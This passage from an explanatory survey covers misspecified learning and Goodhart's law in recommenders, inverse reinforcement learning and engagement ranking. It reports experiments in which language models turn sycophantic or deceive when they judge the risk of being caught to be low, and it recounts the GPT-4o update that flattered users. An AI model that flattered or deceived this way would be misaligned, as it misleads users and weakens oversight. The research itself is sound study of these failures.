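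*θ* = *s* × *p_S* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p_H*)

It counts every approval of an honest answer as evidence against agreement, and every disapproval as evidence for it. It then agrees if *θ* is above 0.5 and is honest if *θ* is below 0.5. There are four main regimes, illustrated here with example numbers:

| *p_S* | *p_H* | *θ* if it always agrees | *θ* if it is always honest | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
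| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Either, depending on its history |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Switches back and forth |

In the third row, people approve of honesty more often than agreement. But an assistant that has agreed in more than 75% of its answers will conclude that agreement works and keep agreeing. In the fourth row, people mostly disapprove of whatever the assistant does, and it takes this as evidence for doing the opposite. These two cases closely resemble the shop that locks in and the shop that keeps switching.

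An assistant that could estimate the two approval rates separately would be honest whenever *p_H* was higher than *p_S*, as it is in the last three rows. The misspecified assistant is certain to be honest only if *p_H* is above 0.5 and *p_S* is below 0.5. So rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough to guarantee honesty from this learner. People would also have to disapprove of agreement more than half the time.

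### Testing the four regimes

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models answered questions that contained factual errors, and could either agree with the user or correct the error. A program then approved or disapproved of each answer with set probabilities. The researchers tried a grid of 100 combinations of *p_S* and *p_H*, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each. The models learned only from a record of the last ten rounds in their prompts, without retraining.

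The results broadly matched the table. The models were nearly always honest when only honesty usually won approval, and nearly always sycophantic when only agreement did. When honesty and agreement both usually won approval, behaviour varied widely between runs. When neither did, the models switched most often.

This result supports the predicted pattern but is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a program that repeated its last answer after approval and changed it after disapproval would behave in a broadly similar way without any belief that agreement and honesty are opposites. The experiment also does not show whether training, which changes a model's parameters over many more examples, would lead to the same four regimes.

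In another experiment, the models chose between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one that earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was caught. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The researchers used instructions to limit which chances of getting caught the models would consider. Models limited to chances of at most 10% kept deceiving nearly every time, even when the program always caught them. Those limited to chances of at least 90% almost never deceived, even when there was no risk.

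Berk's result would predict the same for a learner that really could not consider other chances. If the true chance is 100% and the highest allowed belief is 10%, the learner settles on 10%, at which deception still seems worth 80 points. But the language models may just have been following instructions about what to believe. Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build suitably pessimistic beliefs into AI systems instead of relying on rewards and penalties. Such a system would be safe in this game, but it would also turn down harmless actions that it wrongly believed to be risky, and without trying them, it would get no evidence that it was wrong.

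## When a wrong model still gives the right answer

How much a wrong model matters depends on what the learner uses it for. The horror-only platform had a wrong model of its viewer but still gave them the feed they wanted. It went wrong only when it used that model to predict the effect of a new algorithm.

### Four ways to be right

A learner can be right about a user's type, how users rank by type, the best action under its current rule, or what would happen under a different rule. Being right about one does not guarantee being right about the next.

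Suppose a music service wants to know what share of jazz tracks each of three listeners enjoys, and sends a jazz playlist to anyone above 50%. The true shares are 80%, 60% and 30%. Here are four sets of estimates that the service might reach:

| Estimates | Types | Ranking | Who gets the playlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 30% | Right | Right | Right |
| 90%, 70%, 40% | Wrong | Right | Right |
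| 70%, 90%, 40% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 95%, 75%, 55% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

The second row could come from everyone gaming equally, which is harmless here. The ranking in the last row is still correct, but the third listener gets a playlist they will mostly dislike.

Even the perfect estimates in the first row are not enough to predict the effect of a new rule. Suppose the service starts giving concert tickets to anyone who plays at least 70% of the jazz tracks it offers. The listener who enjoys 60% now has a reason to play a few more. To predict whether they will, the service would need to know how listeners respond to rewards as well as what they like.

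### Honest ratings that mislead

A learner can get a ranking wrong even when every user is honest. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, show how this happens with ratings. In their model, users arrive one at a time and each chooses one of *K* items, such as hotels. What hotel *i* is worth to user *t* is

value = *Qᵢ* + *θᵢₜ* + noise

*Qᵢ* is the hotel's quality, which the platform wants to learn. *θᵢₜ* is the user's taste, perhaps for a room near the water, which the user knows and the platform does not. The platform publishes a score for each hotel. Users add their own tastes to the scores, choose the hotel with the highest total, and truthfully report what it was worth to them.

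Suppose that a user's taste for each hotel is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and that the platform uses average ratings as its scores. The top hotel attracts people with a taste for it and people with no taste for any particular hotel, who take the first on the list. If the scores are less than 1 apart, a hotel further down attracts only people with a taste for it. All of its ratings therefore include the extra 1 for taste, while many of the top hotel's ratings do not.

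With 100 hotels and *p* = 1/50, 2% of users have a taste for the top hotel and about 13% have no taste for any hotel. Only about one in eight of the top hotel's guests has a taste for it, so its average rating is *Q*₁ + 0.13. The second-best hotel averages *Q*₂ + 1. If their qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, the better hotel averages 0.93 and the worse one 1.5. The better hotel cannot stay at the top, because being there lowers its rating.

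Schmit and Riquelme prove that this happens whenever

*Q*₁ − *Q*₂ < (1 − *p*)ᴷ / ((1 − *p*)ᴷ + *p*)

With these numbers, any gap below 0.86 is small enough. If qualities run from 0 to 1, that covers nearly every case.

The measure of harm is *regret*, the total value that users lose by not choosing the hotel that is best for them. When the second-best hotel is at the top, the 13% of users with no particular taste choose it and lose 0.3 each, an average of about 0.04 across all users. The share of time that the best hotel is out of first place never shrinks to zero, so regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of users. The proof also covers more careful methods such as Thompson sampling, as long as their scores settle on each hotel's average rating. Trying out more hotels does not help, because the bias comes from which users choose each hotel.

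Nobody in this model lies or tries to influence the platform, and the average rating correctly measures how much a hotel's current guests like it. The rating still misleads the platform because moving a hotel up the list brings in different guests.

### Asking how it compared with expectations

Schmit and Riquelme suggest asking users how an item compared with what they expected. A user expects the published score plus their own taste, so the answer is

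value − (score + *θᵢₜ*) = *Qᵢ* − score + noise

A guest's private taste cancels out when they report how a stay compared with their expectations. Suppose a hotel has a quality of 0.8 and a score of 0.6. A guest with a taste for it expects 1.6 and gets 1.8, while a guest without one expects 0.6 and gets 0.8. Both report that the stay was 0.2 better than expected, and the platform adds 0.2 to the score to get the true quality.

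The estimates are then consistent. If tastes vary enough that someone occasionally chooses even a hotel with a poor score, regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of users. This bound rises by the same amount from one million users to ten million as from 100,000 to one million. The platform does not have to persuade anyone to try unpopular hotels, because people with unusual tastes do so anyway.

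Removing the bias from ratings does not always make them good training data. Schmit and Riquelme also simulated 2,000 users and 500 items, with a recommender that looks for a few underlying patterns of taste. They trained it on ratings from users who had been getting perfect recommendations. Its recommendations were barely better than none, even when they first subtracted each user's private taste from the ratings. Training on randomly assigned items worked best. A good recommender may therefore produce poor data for training the next one, since its users rarely try anything that does not suit them.

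Schmit and Riquelme did not test their question on real users, who would have to remember what they had expected. The question also doesn't help platforms that rely on clicks or viewing time, because they don't ask users anything. Such a platform could instead assign items at random to a small group of users and compare the results. A guest who wants to promote a favourite hotel can also lie in answer to either question.

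### Inferring what people want from what they do

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's goals from their behaviour. It describes the goals with a reward function, which says how much each outcome is worth to the person. The learner also needs a behavioural model, which says how someone with those goals would act. The simplest assumes that people always act optimally. A more forgiving one, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that better actions are more likely:

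probability of action *a* ∝ exp(*β* × long-run value of *a*)

A higher *β* means that the person picks the best action more reliably.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a learner with unlimited data and a wrong behavioural model still gets the right answer. The weaker of their two standards requires the inferred rewards to lead to the same best plans as the true rewards, and the stronger requires them to rank all possible plans correctly.

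A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard if people try every action sometimes and take the best action more often than any other. How they divide their mistakes among the other actions doesn't matter. The learner meets the stronger standard only if people are Boltzmann-rational, though it can be wrong about *β*. A learner that assumes people are optimal is not robust to any departure from its model.

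Suppose a viewer likes horror best, then comedy, then drama. The menu lists drama first, so the viewer chooses horror 50% of the time, drama 30% and comedy 20%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that horror is the favourite but wrongly ranks drama second. If the service lost its horror films, this learner would recommend drama instead of comedy. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour does even worse. Because the viewer has chosen all three, it infers that the viewer likes them equally.

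If the viewer were Boltzmann-rational with a *β* of 2 and the learner assumed a *β* of 1, the learner would overestimate the differences in value between the three kinds of film by a factor of two, but it would still rank the three kinds correctly.

When actions have later consequences, the learner also needs to know what each action leads to and how much the person cares about the future. Skalse and Abate show that nearly all natural behavioural models fail both standards if the learner is wrong about either. Even a learner with the correct behavioural model may infer rewards that give the best plans now but the wrong ones if the consequences of actions change or the person comes to care more or less about the future.

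### How much damage a small error does

The 2022 results treat an inference as either right or wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct inference. An arbitrarily small error about how much people discount the future can lead to inferred rewards that are almost unrelated to the true ones.

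Suppose someone values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. To them, a loan that pays $90,000 now and costs $100,000 next month is worth nothing, so they are indifferent between a job that comes with this loan and an otherwise identical job without it. A learner that assumes they value next month's dollar at 91 cents calculates that the loan costs them $1,000. To explain their indifference, it infers that, apart from the loan, they value the first job $1,000 more than the second. A bigger loan would cause a bigger error, although the learner is wrong by only one cent per dollar.

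The theorem allows for loans of any size, but real preferences may not involve loans of every size. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. One would then have to be sure that the true reward function was not among those ruled out.

Skalse and Abate also find that small errors in observed behaviour can reverse an inferred preference. One viewer might slightly prefer horror to comedy and choose horror 50.1% of the time, while another slightly prefers comedy and chooses horror 49.9% of the time. A learner could easily confuse the two. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, this confusion is the largest possible error, because the measure compares only rankings, not the strength of preferences. A film service might reasonably ignore the error, since a viewer with such a weak preference loses almost nothing.

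Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too begin with a worst case, in which people with certain rewards are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to take almost exactly the actions that appear in the data. The range of actions affected is so narrow that people's overall behaviour barely changes, so the model has a very small KL divergence from the truth. But a learner that relies on this model can infer completely different rewards. Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

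They then prove that under a condition called *strong log-concavity*,

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/*c*) × KL divergence

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. If *c* is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving that typical error would require a model with a quarter of the divergence.

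Roughly, the condition requires people to respond consistently as their preferences get stronger. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become tastier. Strategic users may violate this condition. A viewer with a mild interest in celebrity gossip may click on it, while one who loves it may skip it to keep it from taking over their feed. As the liking for gossip grows, skipping becomes less likely and then more likely, so the guarantee may not cover people who manage their feeds.

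Hong and colleagues tested their result on simulated players in grid mazes and a moon-landing game, and on data from ten people who played the landing game. The learner had to infer where the players were trying to land. Its inferences improved as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake.

This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, and its model improved by moving directly towards the right answer, which researchers can't do if they don't know that answer. The theorem also puts an upper limit on the error, but doesn't show that every improvement in the model reduces it. It is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's finding that a model which predicted people's behaviour better did not improve inference.

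Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' measure of error, which compares rewards number by number. By this measure, rewards of 1 for horror and 0 for comedy are far from rewards of 10 and 0, although both favour horror. Rewards of 0.01 for horror and 0 for comedy are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, even though the first set favours horror and the second favours comedy.

For a designer with limited time, identifying the kind of mistake people make may matter most. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality did very badly with short-sighted people. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality did much better, even if it assumed the wrong degree. These results are consistent with the theorem about discounting, because the theorem covers the worst possible rewards, while the simulations used a limited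 set of tasks.

### When people learn from one another

So far, each user has acted on their own tastes and knowledge. But buyers often rely on what other people buy, and a platform that infers quality from sales is then learning from people who did the same. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, show that a tiny error about other people's tastes can then make everyone's beliefs independent of the truth.

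Suppose that a product's quality is between 0 and 100, and that people judge it by the share of others who buy it. If everyone believed that the quality was *q*, the share who bought it would be

actual share = 50% + 0.50 × (*q* − 50)%

People slightly underestimate how much tastes vary, so they think that sales respond a little more strongly to quality:

expected share = 50% + 0.51 × (*q* − 50)%

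Expected and actual sales never differ by more than half a percentage point. Suppose the true quality is 90 and everyone initially believes this. They expect 70.4% of people to buy the product, but only 70% do. A quality of 89.2 would best explain this, so they adopt that belief. Acting on it lowers sales to 69.6%, and they revise their estimate to 88.4. Their beliefs keep falling until they reach 50, where expected and actual sales agree. If the true quality were 10, their beliefs would rise to 50 in the same way.

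A single learner with outside data would make only the first of these errors, ending at 89.2. Here the error grows because each revision changes the data. The true quality affects sales only through what people believe about it, so nothing corrects their beliefs. Frick and colleagues call this *decoupling*. Once beliefs settle, they fit the sales figures perfectly, so people have no reason to suspect a mistake.

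The theorem describes where beliefs end up, not how fast they get there. In the full model, people use everything they have seen, rather than only the latest sales as in this simplified version. The long-run approximation that Frick and colleagues derive for the full model implies that the distance from 50 halves only when the number of rounds has grown by a factor of about 2⁵¹, or two million billion, so an error this small would never matter in practice. If people thought that sales responded twice as strongly as they do, the distance would halve each time the number of rounds quadrupled.

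Fresh information also limits the damage. Suppose 10% of buyers ignore sales and know the true quality from their own tests, and everyone else knows these buyers exist. Beliefs then settle at about 83 instead of 50. If only 1% of buyers run their own tests, beliefs settle at about 63.

Having fewer possibilities to choose between also helps. If people knew that the quality must be 10, 50 or 90, they would stay at 90, because sales of 70% are much closer to the 70.4% they expect at that quality than to the 50% they would expect at a quality of 50. Frick and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency might therefore do better to publish vaguer information.

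Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, show that under some conditions people are almost certain to learn the truth if everyone's model is close enough to correct. They assume that there are only two possible states of the world, such as a good product and a bad one, and that people agree about which evidence and which choices point towards which state, though not about how strongly. They also assume that, whatever people currently believe, some action is always more common when the product is good and another when it is bad. A small group of people who always act on their own information is enough to ensure this last condition.

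Sometimes a slightly wrong model is better than the correct one. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), people act one after another and misjudge how good other people's information is. According to the summary of this result in *Learning about informativeness* (2024), if they underrate it slightly, on average only a finite number of them ever choose wrongly. They presumably do better because they rely more on their own information, which gives the people after them something new to learn from.

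### Learning when users ignore advice

A platform's recommendations can also hide what its users know. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) gives the example of a navigation app that has data on traffic but not on which roads are dangerous. Local drivers know which roads to avoid, so if they ignore the app's advice, the app can infer that its estimate of the road is wrong.

This works only if drivers sometimes ignore the advice. Suppose a shortcut has a hazard that drivers would accept only if it saved them at least ten minutes, but the app's model sets this threshold at two minutes. The app recommends the shortcut whenever it is more than two minutes faster. Drivers don't know the exact saving, so if the shortcut saves 12 minutes on average when the app recommends it, they will take it every time, even on days when it saves only five. The app gives the right advice on most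 days but never gets data that would reveal the hazard.

Komiyama and Noda prove that learning slows dramatically as the app improves, because good advice leads people to follow it blindly. Their solution is to add a message for when the app rates the two routes about equally. In the example, this would be when the shortcut saves about two minutes. Drivers would then know that the saving was far too small and stay on the main road, which would show that the app had underestimated the hazard. If they took the shortcut instead, that would show that the app had overestimated it.

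With this extra message, the total loss to drivers stays below a fixed limit no matter how many use the app. In one simulation, the loss was 99% lower than when the app always recommended a route. The method needs no ratings, so it avoids the bias that Schmit and Riquelme describe. But it assumes that drivers are experts who understand how the app chooses its messages and that they all want the same thing from a route. Each driver also uses the app only once, so they have no reason to manipulate it, unlike a listener managing a feed.

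### Whether wrong models survive competition

When learners compete and respond to one another, those with wrong models need not lose out to those with correct ones. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised September 2025) shows this by comparing how much groups with different models actually earn.

People can do well with a wrong model such as an *illusion of control*, the belief that results depend only on one's own actions. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

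Now suppose that one firm believes the price depends only on its own output, *q*. Its rival understands the market and responds by producing (12 − *q*)/2. The price is therefore

12 − *q* − (12 − *q*)/2 = 6 − *q*/2

so the first firm's belief fits its data perfectly. Its best choice under that belief is to produce 6. The rival produces 3, the price is 3, and the deluded firm earns 18 while its rival earns 9. The mistake works like a commitment to produce a lot, and the rival has to adjust.

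The firm also benefits from learning. In a market twice as large, its data would lead it to produce 12, while a firm with one fixed belief would keep producing 6. He and Libgober identify conditions under which a wrong model can displace the correct one only if it allows this kind of learning.

The advantage depends on who else is in the market, since two firms that each produced 6 would drive the price to zero. He and Libgober also show that some wrong models do badly while they are rare but well once they are common, because the people who hold them then learn from encounters with each other. A lender or platform that outperforms its rivals may therefore still have a wrong model of its users.

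### Conditions and ways to check them

Most of these guarantees depend on conditions that nobody has tested on a working platform. The last column of this table lists ways a platform might test those conditions.

| Condition | What the learner gets right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming shifts everyone's data by the same amount | Ranking of types | Measure the types of a random sample independently and see whether the error is the same for everyone |
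| Ratings do not depend on the private tastes that led people to choose an item | Quality of items, with enough data | Assign items at random to a small group and compare their ratings with everyone else's |
| People choose their best option more often than any other | Best action in the current setting | Ask a random sample which option they prefer and compare the answers with their most common choices |
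| People are Boltzmann-rational, with any *β* | Ranking of all options | For one-off choices, remove an option and see whether the odds between the others stay the same |
| Behaviour satisfies strong log-concavity | Rewards, with an error limited by the error in the model | Look for actions that become less common and then more common as people report a stronger liking |
| There are two possible states, people agree on what evidence points to which, and some always act on their own information | The true state, despite small errors about other people | Hide sales figures from a random group and see whether their choices still reflect quality |
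| Expert users get a separate message when the options are nearly equal | What users know, as well as the best action | Count how often users go against the advice, since a rate near zero means that the learner has stopped learning |
| The learner knows users' types and how they respond to rules | Predictions under a different rule | Try the new rule on a random group for long enough that they adapt to it |

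## What optimisation does to engagement signals

Most of the guarantees so far concern a learner that uses behaviour only to infer what users are like. Platforms also use behaviour as a target. They train their ranking systems to increase clicks, viewing time or thumbs-ups, then search millions of items for the ones that score highest. The harder they search, the more likely they are to pick items whose scores overstate their value.

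### Four ways to break the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can weaken its relationship with the goal behind it.

*Regressional* failures come from noise. Suppose a video's viewing time reflects its value to viewers plus random noise, such as phones left playing in an empty room, and that value and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A video that scores four points above average will then typically be only two points better than average, because noise typically accounts for half of its lead. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it need not do much harm, since the video with the highest score is still the best guess for the most valuable one.

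*Extremal* failures occur when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the platform learned the relationship between engagement and enjoyment. Among videos of up to 20 minutes, longer viewing may well indicate more enjoyment. But a platform that looks for the longest viewing times will find eight-hour recordings of rain, which people play while they sleep.

*Causal* failures come from the platform's own interventions. People who enjoy a video may be more likely to start another, so the number of videos per session is some evidence of enjoyment. If the platform starts the next video automatically, the number goes up without anyone enjoying the videos more.

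*Adversarial* failures require other people with their own aims. If a platform pays creators for every minute watched, they may stretch a two-minute recipe video to ten minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of backfiring incentive a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Only adversarial failures require people to act strategically, so a platform whose users and creators all behaved sincerely would still face the other three. But not every strategic user falls into the adversarial category, which Manheim and Garrabrant define by a conflict of goals. The punk fan who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated weakened the link between thumbs-ups and enjoyment, but wanted the same thing as the music service.

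### Why very large errors matter

Noise sounds like the mildest of these problems. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that noise alone can make optimisation harmful if very large errors are common enough. Their model is

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal.

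The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of videos worth 1 and worth 0 to viewers, and one of them gets a high score. This table shows how many times more likely the video is to be worth 1 than 0:

| Score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 32 |
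| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 290 million | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error has a probability density that falls as 1/*ξ*⁵.

A score of 20 requires an error of 19 if the video is worth 1, and an error of 20 if it is worthless. If errors are normally distributed, both are extremely unlikely, but an error of 20 is so much less likely than one of 19 that the score is overwhelming evidence of value. If errors follow a power law, an error of 20 is nearly as common as one of 19, so the score is almost no evidence of value. Exponential errors are the borderline case, where a higher score is no stronger evidence than a lower one.

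Now suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the power-law error, videos that score above 2 are worth 0.71 on average, but those that score above 20 are worth only 0.52, barely more than a video picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the *strong* form of Goodhart's law, because further optimisation makes things worse. In the *weak* form, which exponential errors produce here, further optimisation brings no benefit.

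Heavy tails are a problem when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, because the highest scores then come mostly from mistakes. If the goal has the heavier tail, perhaps because a few videos change people's lives, the highest scores come mostly from excellent videos and optimisation works very well.

A high overall correlation between engagement and value doesn't show that the top recommendations are good. In one heavy-tailed case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if the correlation is 0.99, a platform should select no less than the top 14% of items. To safely select the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that picks ten videos out of a million selects the top 0.001%. If the errors are instead normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, their formula suggests that the measure stays informative until the platform is picking about one item in 50 billion.

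El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a platform choosing between 100,000 versions of a recommender. The content people have already seen shapes what they ask for next, and the platform underestimates this effect. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across the versions. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction scored only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. The researchers chose the settings of this toy example, but it shows that picking the version with the highest measured satisfaction can give a very poor result even when measured and true satisfaction are well correlated.

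### When the worst items have the largest errors

On a real platform, errors are unlikely to be independent of value, because a creator with nothing to say has more reason to write a misleading headline. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore drop the assumption of independence and work out two cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

In one, the goal and the error are both normal, and the goal varies more than the error does. The platform keeps only items that score above a cutoff *m*. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance, then for high cutoffs

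average value of the remaining items ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 if value and error are unrelated. It drops to 0.62 if good items tend to be overrated (*c* = 0.3) and rises to 0.78 if they tend to be underrated (*c* = −0.3), because an underrated item has to be better to reach the cutoff. Value keeps rising with the score in every case, but the correlation between score and value *among the remaining items* still fades to zero, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the *benign* form of the law.

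In the other case, the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors, and the errors have a heavy tail. Optimisation then drives the goal towards its minimum of zero, which is much worse than falling back to the average. If the probability density of the error *ξ* is proportional to 1/*ξᵇ* (*b* is now an exponent) and the smallest possible error is 1, the average value of items that score above *m* is roughly 1/*m*ᵇ⁻¹. The average value is 1 across all items, but among those that score above 10 it is about 0.01 if *b* is 3 and about 0.0001 if *b* is 5.

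This reverses part of the earlier result, because a *lighter* tail now does more damage. When large errors are rarer, only an extremely bad item is likely to have one, so a very high score points to an even worse item. A platform would therefore need to know both how common the largest errors are and which items have them.

### What producers do with the target

Creators who compete for attention can produce exactly this pattern, since they decide how misleading their content will be. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each choose a level of quality *q* and an amount of clickbait *g*. In one version,

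engagement = *q* + *g*

user's payoff = *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*

creator's cost = *q* + *γg*

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for clickbait, *α* is their payoff from content that took no effort, and *γ* is below 1, so clickbait takes less effort than quality. An appearance in the feed is worth 1 to a creator. Users ignore items that give them a negative payoff, so the platform shows the item with the highest engagement among the rest.

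Suppose there are two creators, *t* and *α* are both 1, and clickbait is free. Each creator adds clickbait until the user barely wants to watch, which happens at *g* = *q* + 1. Better content can carry more clickbait before people give up on it, so quality and clickbait rise together. Solving for the creators' best strategies gives these averages for the item that the user sees:

| How the platform chooses | Quality | Clickbait | User's payoff |
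|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |

Ranking by engagement gets creators to work just as hard on quality as ranking by quality does, but clickbait cancels out everything the user would have gained. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and *α* is positive, the user would be better off with a random choice between two items that took no effort to make. With two types of user, engagement ranking can do better than random choice.

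Making clickbait harder to produce can also lower quality, because creators have to spend part of their effort on clickbait to stay competitive. In the example, average quality falls from 0.67 when clickbait takes no effort to 0.14 when a unit of it takes half as much effort as a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game them. But users in the example get a higher average payoff when clickbait takes effort, about 0.08 rather than 0, because some creators then use less of it.

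Ranking by engagement can even reduce engagement. When users differ a lot in their tolerance for clickbait, each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which ranking by quality would produce more engagement. They acknowledge that platforms can't observe quality directly, but suggest that even occasional user feedback about it might be worth using.

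In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated producers who care only about their rank. The researchers had one language model rank documents from six areas, such as retail, news and debate, as answers to users' questions. A program then identified the features that the top 10% shared. Another language model rewrote some of the remaining documents to match those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. The researchers repeated this for 20 rounds without changing the ranking model.

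A third model judged the documents' quality. At the start, documents closer to the winning profile tended to be better. This correlation was weaker after 20 rounds in all six areas, by 0.068 on average, although it remained positive. In a control experiment, the documents moved towards randomly chosen features instead, and the correlation changed much less:

| Area | Change when documents imitated the winners | Change with random targets |
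|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail, but the producers made rank a less reliable guide to quality. The effect is modest, and these producers were programs that got clean information about what wins. Real producers have to guess what wins, though they can also plan ahead and respond to one another.

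### What engagement ranking promotes

The best evidence on a real feed comes from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

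The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more hostile to the reader's opponents and left readers feeling worse about them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore still slightly useful for inferring what people wanted overall, but it was misleading for politics, and an average across all tweets would have hidden this difference.

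Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from showing fewer tweets from the other side. The share of tweets hostile to the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covers only a single moment. It probably misses part of the algorithm's effect, because tweets by creators who have learned to write for the algorithm also appear in the chronological feed.

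Immorlica and colleagues used data from the same project to test their prediction that clickbait and quality rise together. Angrier tweets tended to have more "favourites", with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support, because favourites are a form of engagement and may be a poor measure of quality.

More recent work on the platform, now called X, supports this. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study that asked 715 users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them, apparently because people often reply to things they disagree with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds around values they chose, and the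 order of posts in those feeds did not correlate with the engagement ranking.

However, audits like these can't show which part of an algorithm is responsible. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithm showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than they would have seen from the accounts they followed, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. Giving each group more of what it agrees with would not explain the increase for left-leaning users, so something other than personal taste seems to affect the ranking.

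A field experiment on the social network Bluesky avoids this problem because the researchers built the algorithms themselves. They randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is good evidence that engagement ranking itself promotes outrage, at least among Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users.

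### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies can make the same mistake with thumbs-ups. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with a mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Ratings were therefore only one contributor, and the company did not publish an experiment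 isolating their effect.

OpenAI's tests before launch failed to catch the new model's sycophancy. The company gave the model to a small group of users and measured their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The results looked good, but if users tend to reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings will also do well in a test based on ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it.

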